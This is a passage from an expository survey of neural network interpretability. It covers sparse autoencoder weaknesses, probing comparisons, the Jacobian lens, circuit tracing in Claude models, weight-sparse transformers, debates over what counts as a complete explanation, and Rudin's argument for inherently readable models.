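More seriously, the penalty affects which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose the model represents "U.S. city" as the direction (1, 0) and "New York" as (0, 1), so that text about New York has the representation (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two directions would need both features at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If its "New York" feature pointed along (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone would reconstruct the same point at an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. So the loss is lower if the "U.S. city" feature stays at zero for New York. Researchers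 call this feature absorption. Someone who labels the general feature "U.S. cities" from its strongest examples wouldn't notice that it misses New York.

A related problem is feature splitting, where an autoencoder has many narrow features where a person would expect one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, saw it in a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became narrower as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary makes this problem worse, even though it reconstructs the activations better.

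### Do the features help with anything?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's, but researchers can test whether autoencoders help with a task that matters for other reasons. A few studies did this in 2024, with mixed results. Marks and colleagues found that autoencoder features could help identify and remove bias in classifiers, while Farrell and colleagues found that adjusting such features was less effective than other methods at removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

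In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders by training probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear classifier to them. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier directly on the activations.

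They then imagined a researcher who tries every available probe and keeps whichever does best on validation examples. With plenty of data, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on test examples would have been slightly worse than without the option. Adding autoencoders also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with an ordinary linear probe, they gave no advantage when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. Autoencoders ought to have helped most in these difficult conditions, because a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting.

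One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in test examples written in a different language from the training examples. The eight features with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the test examples by 0.024. So the labels helped locate a fault, although the faulty probe itself came from the autoencoder.

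Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a single, more practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on the best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

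They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original h, and this probe was worse too. The reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent, so the weakness doesn't come only from using a few features at a time. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model. In that case, the autoencoder could be working as intended while the linear probe blends many concepts into a useful mixture. The experiments also test whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on a few clearly named concepts, an assumption that has little to do with autoencoders. If the assumption is false, even a perfect autoencoder would have lost to the probe.

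Linear probes are also hard to beat at probing because they are trained on labelled examples of exactly the property in question. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. The Google DeepMind team used one to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar benefits from simpler methods.

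There is some positive evidence from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. Conmy and Nanda found a single autoencoder feature for anger in GPT-2 XL that steered better than a direction from earlier work, but their results for weddings were mixed. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seems to reduce absorption considerably. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team behind the 113-task comparison, says that it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious autoencoders, but that this is different from believing the current ones are great. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

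### Reading what a model could put into words

An autoencoder finds features that someone then has to label. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead start with the labels, which are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. For each token, they look for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later in the text.

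An older technique, the logit lens, applies the output weights to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. This works poorly in earlier layers, because they use different directions for the same content. The new technique, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects for the difference with one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the representation of the token at position t in layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the representation in the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the output weights gives a score for each vocabulary entry, and the highest-scoring entries are the readout.

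These are derivatives, as in a saliency map, but the average removes effects specific to one text and leaves a direction's general tendency to make the model output a word. The readout can therefore include words that the model never outputs. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

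To test whether the model used this representation, the researchers measured how far the activation extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, left everything else unchanged and ran the remaining layers. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts with an unstated middle step, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

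### Why interventions are stronger evidence

Like a linear probe, the readout alone can't show whether the model uses a representation, because something earlier in the network may cause both the representation and the answer. Setting the activation by hand makes its value independent of the earlier parts of the network, so if the output then changes, the activation must be able to affect it.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how much this matters. They gave the model short passages in a language that the prompt never named, with four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the question:

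| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. A researcher who had only recorded the readouts would probably have concluded that the model relied on this representation in every task, but only the first two tasks depended on it.

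An intervention that has no effect also needs careful interpretation. The model continued the passage in Spanish, so it must also have had information about the language in some form that the swap did not affect. An intervention that does have an effect can mislead if it pushes the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use, or changes more than the experimenter intended.

The swap in the spider example might have changed the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer itself. Swaps of the middle step took effect at layers about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

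They also asked whether the lens finds the part of the representation that matters. For 90 prompts, they averaged activations over many other prompts that implied the same middle step, which gave a direction for the concept without using the lens. They split this direction into a sum of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder, then swapped each part separately:

| What they swapped | Share of the variance | Answers that changed to match |
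|---|---|---|
| Part made of lens directions | About 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its normal value | About 85–90% | 6% |

A small part of the representation therefore had most of the effect on reasoning, and the rest acted mostly through that part in later layers. The researchers compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a small amount of information is available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether their finding has anything to do with subjective experience.

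The lens has limits. It has directions only for concepts that are single tokens, unless researchers extend it. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In a test where one swap (such as France for China) had to change the answers to several different questions, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Country names worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that differ from those of the number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The lens directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the lens leaves most of what a layer contains unread.

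The main results also come from the company that built the models. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* collects responses from experts whom the company invited, which are useful criticism but not independent replication. Two of these experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the study. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic team and that the report changed partly as a result.

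### Circuit tracing

Lenses and autoencoders can show which concepts are present in a layer, but not how one concept leads to another, because we still can't interpret the neurons in between. Ameisen and colleagues replace these neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each of its features takes in the representation at one layer and helps predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones add to the representation. The loss again combines prediction error with a sparsity penalty.

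Putting these features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model, which leaves the original's attention operations as they are. In the largest version for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of prompts. (The researchers tested only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident, to exclude easy cases.)

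To study one prompt, they first remove the remaining differences. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, and fix the attention proportions and the normalization at the values from the original run. The output is then identical to the original's, but only because the error terms make it so. With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

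A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct paths from it to the target. These effects add up to the target's value before its nonlinearity is applied. The attribution graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and an edge for every direct effect. Because the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, a program removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 per cent. A person then groups features with similar meanings.

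*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also described the familiar-name features, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

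The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activations. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

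These examples are among the clearest traces of a language model's reasoning so far, but they were selected from the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Several of the failures have known causes. Because the method fixes the attention proportions, it can't explain why a model attends to one token rather than another. For example, Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model recognized the correct date. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the request were error terms, so the researchers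 couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

The replacement model can also compute the same result as the original through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Labels are another source of error. For additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 possible pairs, and they found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Concepts such as refusal have no complete table of cases to check against, so similar mistakes there are much harder to catch.

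Other researchers can now run the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for use on open models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Training networks to be easier to read

All these tools try to interpret a network after it has been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train the network to be easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron then has so few connections that it is hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

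The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text.

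The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later, an attention operation uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts. The small circuits were enough to perform their tasks well, and deleting them from an otherwise intact model severely reduced its performance on those tasks.

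Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake on new inputs, which is better evidence for their explanation than a diagram that fits the old ones. To close nested lists in Python, one model tracks how many brackets are open by averaging the output of a bracket detector over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat a long enough nested list as a flat one, and it did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

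The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of parameters fixed, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable models.

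The clean examples also give a favorable picture, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contain neurons with several roles, though to a lesser extent than ordinary models do.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights rather than circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own, far more than in an ordinary model used as a control. A single weight may still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

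To interpret models that people already use, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer model, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

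## Could a complete explanation exist that a person can follow?

A network's formula and weights are a complete explanation of its output. The digit network has only 13,002 parameters, so a patient person could use them to classify an image by hand. The 12,960 multiplications would take 18 hours at five seconds each, and the person would then know that the network's answer is 3 but have little idea why. It is unknown whether a network also has a complete explanation that is short and meaningful enough for a person to follow.

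### Meanings of "interpretable" and "opaque"

Lipton (2016) objects in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers call models interpretable without defining the word. He separates four meanings, and how interpretable the digit network is depends on which one is used.

| Meaning | Requirement | The digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole model in reasonable time | 18 hours for a single image |
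| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning | The pixels have one, but typical weights don't |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training procedure well enough to know what it will produce | Each step is clear, but no proof guarantees a good result |
| Post-hoc explanation | A separate method gives useful information about the model's predictions | Possible, for example with a saliency map or a display of similar training images |

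None of these meanings neatly separates neural networks from other models. A person can work through the exclusive-or network in seconds but can't take in a decision tree with thousands of branches. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age.

Lipton points out that people have none of the first three kinds of transparency. We accept the explanations they give after the fact, although these may not describe how they reached the decision. An admissions office may say it chose students for "leadership" when it in fact discriminated. Post-hoc explanations of networks can mislead in the same way, especially if developers design them to satisfy an audience.

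Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale at which algorithms operate. A company can end secrecy about the digit network by publishing its weights, and a person who lacks training can take a course. Neither reduces the scale, so a specialist with full access still has 13,002 numbers to understand. Facchini and Termine add that what counts as opaque depends on a person's purposes, knowledge and cognitive abilities.

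Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of a program's algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. An engineer knows the digit network's training algorithm and can trace how the code multiplies and adds, but doesn't know the rule the trained network uses to tell a 3 from an 8, and so lacks functional transparency for the part that training produced. With run transparency, the engineer might discover that a scanner supplied black digits on white when the network had learned from white digits on black. The engineer can find this fault without knowing anything about the hidden units, which supports Creel's view that one kind of transparency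 can be enough for a particular goal.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if a readable explanation exists, researchers need a way to tell it from its rivals. Suppose a network computes exclusive-or in two ways at once and averages the results:

score = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(d₁ + d₂)

The units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) come from the second section, and the other two are d₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and d₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The score is 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match, and the network answers "differ" if the score is above 0.25. If a researcher deletes the d units, the remaining network still classifies all four images correctly, with a score of 0.5 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match. The explanation would then be "at least one pixel is on, but not both". If the researcher deletes the h units instead, the explanation would be "one pixel is brighter than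 the other". Each explanation reproduces the network's answers but omits half of what it computes.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or, then tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. Each of 85 circuits got every answer right on its own. They then labelled the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, by choosing cut-offs between the units' activations, and kept the labellings in which all the gates fitted together. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

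They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to compute up to four functions at once, perhaps because less of the network was idle. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

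These counts use a lenient standard, because a circuit passes if it works after the researcher has removed everything else. If an explanation had to account for every unit in the two-way exclusive-or network, it would include both routes, and the two short explanations would fail. Méloux and colleagues consider stricter rules like this. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would help, since simplicity never singled out one explanation in their experiments. A rule about which units to include also wouldn't determine where to put the cut-offs.

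The networks are tiny, and nobody has shown that a large language model has the same ambiguity. The researchers reasonably reply that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger networks should show why. But their result concerns whether an explanation is unique. It doesn't imply that readable explanations are missing, since the exclusive-or network has thousands of them.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

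How much an intervention proves depends on how freely researchers can choose what to change. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. If an algorithm describes the network, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The researchers must first decide which part of the activations stores the algorithm's variable. They can consider only individual neurons, allow directions in the activations (a linear map), or allow any reversible transformation of the activations (a nonlinear map).

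With unrestricted maps, a match proves nothing, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
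3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Because the activations identify the input, the map can use them to look up the input, work out the value of the algorithm's variable, and pick new activations that produce the required output. The map then does the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

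The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, two people find something, one gives it to the other, and a language model has to predict the receiver's name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched the model perfectly, even when the model's weights were random. With a linear map, the match was nearly perfect only after the model had finished training.

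The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn such a map from limited examples, or that the map will work on new inputs. The maps in the language task did work on held-out examples, so the problem isn't purely theoretical. But for one algorithm in a different task, even nonlinear maps stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. The second condition can also fail, as in the second section's exclusive-or network, where two images share activations.

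The result therefore does not undermine evidence from linear interventions, such as the spider-and-ant swap in the previous section, as long as the network stores the variable linearly. A rule that permits only linear maps would miss part of any feature with another shape, such as the circle of weekdays. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

### Patterns that people don't perceive

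An explanation in familiar terms, such as "it has whiskers", is incomplete if the network also uses something people don't notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These patterns predict the label well, but people can't make sense of them and small changes to the image destroy them.

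The philosophical study *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that such patterns also help to classify new natural images, so they aren't just accidents of one training set. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same pattern. Other causes remain possible, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, which also made the toy models in an earlier section easier to attack.

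People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can photograph it and describe the results. They might likewise be able to understand a pattern they can't see, though the argument for unreadability assumes they can't. The line between visible and invisible patterns also isn't sharp. In an experiment that the philosophical study describes, people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did well above chance for most of the images.

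A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may track a single property that people have no word for. Someone who could predict its activation on new images would have learned that concept. A pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels is harder to explain, because its shortest description may be the list of weights.

### Is a list of features enough?

Some plans for understanding networks assume that a network represents every variable it computes as a direction, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand on its own. Critics call this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a complete list of these directions, or features, would be a complete description of the network, and people could check it for anything dangerous. There is good evidence that many directions have a clear meaning, but the hypothesis requires that all of them do.

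Some steps in a calculation are hard to understand without learning the procedure. When we add 27 and 38 in columns, for example, we write 5 and carry 1. The carried 1 is necessary, but people who knew only the two numbers and the answer would struggle to say what it stood for. A network may have many such intermediate values, and someone who labels features from the texts that activate them will probably mislabel these values.

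A longer list of features isn't always a better explanation either. Six features, three colors and three shapes, can describe nine kinds of colored shape. A larger dictionary could have a separate entry for each of the nine, and an enormous one could have an entry for every training example, which would make it complete without explaining anything.

A label can also leave a feature unexplained. If we say a network recognizes Arabic text "with an Arabic feature", we still don't know whether the feature responds to the alphabet or to the grammar. And some knowledge may have no feature at all. A chess program could move its knights correctly through the combined effect of many small computations, with no feature that represents the rule.

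These objections all apply to the list of features. A person might still be able to follow the program that uses those features, just as anyone who can add understands the carried 1. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to recover such programs, one prompt at a time.

### Order and disorder behind the same outputs

The program itself may be untidy. In the two-way exclusive-or network, the h units and the d units agree on all four images of black and white pixels. But if both pixels are gray (0.5), the h units give a score of 1 ("differ") and the d units give 0 ("match"). A test on the original images can't reveal this disagreement. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on the observed data but respond differently to interventions.

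In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce disorderly representations. They think these are often fractured, meaning that one piece of knowledge is split into several disconnected pieces. For example, a language model might add prices in one part of the network and ages in another, so correcting a mistake in one would leave the same mistake in the other. They also think the pieces become entangled, so that behaviors that should be independent affect each other.

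This is a hypothesis about a tendency, so a few examples can't settle it, whether they are orderly units such as curve detectors or untidy ones. If it is true, a complete explanation could still exist, but it would be long, because each fragment would need its own account.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

A more hopeful hypothesis is that vision models and language models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who propose this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, report that as these models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. If the hypothesis is right, an explanation of one network would carry over, at least partly, to others.

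One way to measure the similarity is to compare neighbors. Given 1,000 captioned photographs, a vision model identifies each photograph's ten nearest neighbors, and a language model does the same for each caption. If the two lists share four items on average, the overlap is 40 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for unrelated lists. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with this kind of measure, and researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

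*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) as suggesting that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations. It also argues that correlations can't determine what a representation stands for. For instance, if no photograph in the test shows a fox at dusk, a representation of "dog" would look the same as one of "dog or fox at dusk".

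*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that representations can't converge on the common target Huh and colleagues describe, because that target is a probability distribution over events in the world, not a representation.

Different models therefore seem to be similar to some extent, though researchers disagree about how much. Even if all networks converged fully on the same representation, people might still be unable to understand it.

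### When a partial explanation is enough

Most explanations outside AI are partial too. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues cite this example to suggest that it may be unreasonable to expect a unique explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what they care about. The nested-bracket circuit in the previous section met this standard, although it described only a small part of the model.

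Scientists also study the same object at several levels. A psychologist can describe how people remember a phone number without tracing any neurons, and an economist can explain a shortage without following every purchase. But a high-level description can predict well and still explain little. Creel gives the example of a political science model that predicts the governing party will be re-elected when the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but it is hard to say when it will fail without knowing what produces it.

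How much explanation is enough depends on the use. Knowing that a network relies on a hospital's metal marker is enough to reject it for diagnosing pneumonia. Guaranteeing that a network will never do something harmful requires a far more complete explanation, because whatever the explanation omits may cause the harm.

### Models designed to be readable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use models they can read for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that no explanation can be completely faithful to a model, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. If a simpler explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

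This argument is convincing for the kind of explanation she has in mind, a second model that imitates the first, but it is too strong as a general rule because a description can omit details without being false. For example, "It adds the two numbers" is true of a pocket calculator even though it doesn't mention transistors.

A model that imitates another can also get the reasons wrong when its predictions are right. ProPublica, a news organization, fitted a simple model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model can imitate the score by using race even if the score doesn't use it. Rudin argues that this method couldn't settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but she doesn't claim that COMPAS is fair.

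**Tables.** Her best evidence that readable models can be just as accurate comes from data in tables, where each column already has a meaning. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- of any age with more than three prior offenses.

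On data from one Florida county, the two models had similar rates of each kind of error. The long form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

However, COMPAS isn't a neural network. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could read it if it were published. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by replacing a deep network with a readable model. Two of her other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit default, readable models did as well as black boxes. In a project on New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions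 more than changing the algorithm would have.

Rudin also argues from theory that if many different models are nearly equally accurate on the same data, the set of them, which she calls the Rashomon set, is probably large enough to include a simple one. Méloux and colleagues were troubled by a similar variety among explanations, but Rudin sees the variety of models as an advantage because people can pick one they understand. Her argument is only plausible, though, and nothing guarantees a simple model for every task.

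A readable model can still be a bad one. Creel notes that police arrest some groups more often than others for the same crimes, and that arrest records reflect this. Nobody could discover this from the three rules alone, because it requires knowing how the data was produced.

**Images.** A few rules about pixels can't identify a bird, and Rudin agrees that this kind of simplicity makes no sense for photographs. She points to networks that compare parts of a new image with prototypes, which are parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so they are part of the computation. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which they were built, but harder to train. The hidden layers still determine what counts as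 similar, so a person can see which parts the network matched but not always why.

For text and other sequences, there is stronger evidence that making a model understandable involves a trade-off. Lipton reports a case in which linear models came close to the accuracy of recurrent networks, which process sequences, only when people supplied heavily engineered inputs that made the models' parts harder to understand. The weight-sparse transformers described in the previous section also needed far more computing power than equally capable ordinary ones. A readable model can use text once people have turned it into meaningful columns, as with the repair reports in Rudin's power-grid data, but that is much easier than producing text.

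Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from models they keep secret. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Both sides would then have a measured difference in accuracy for each task instead of an assumed one.
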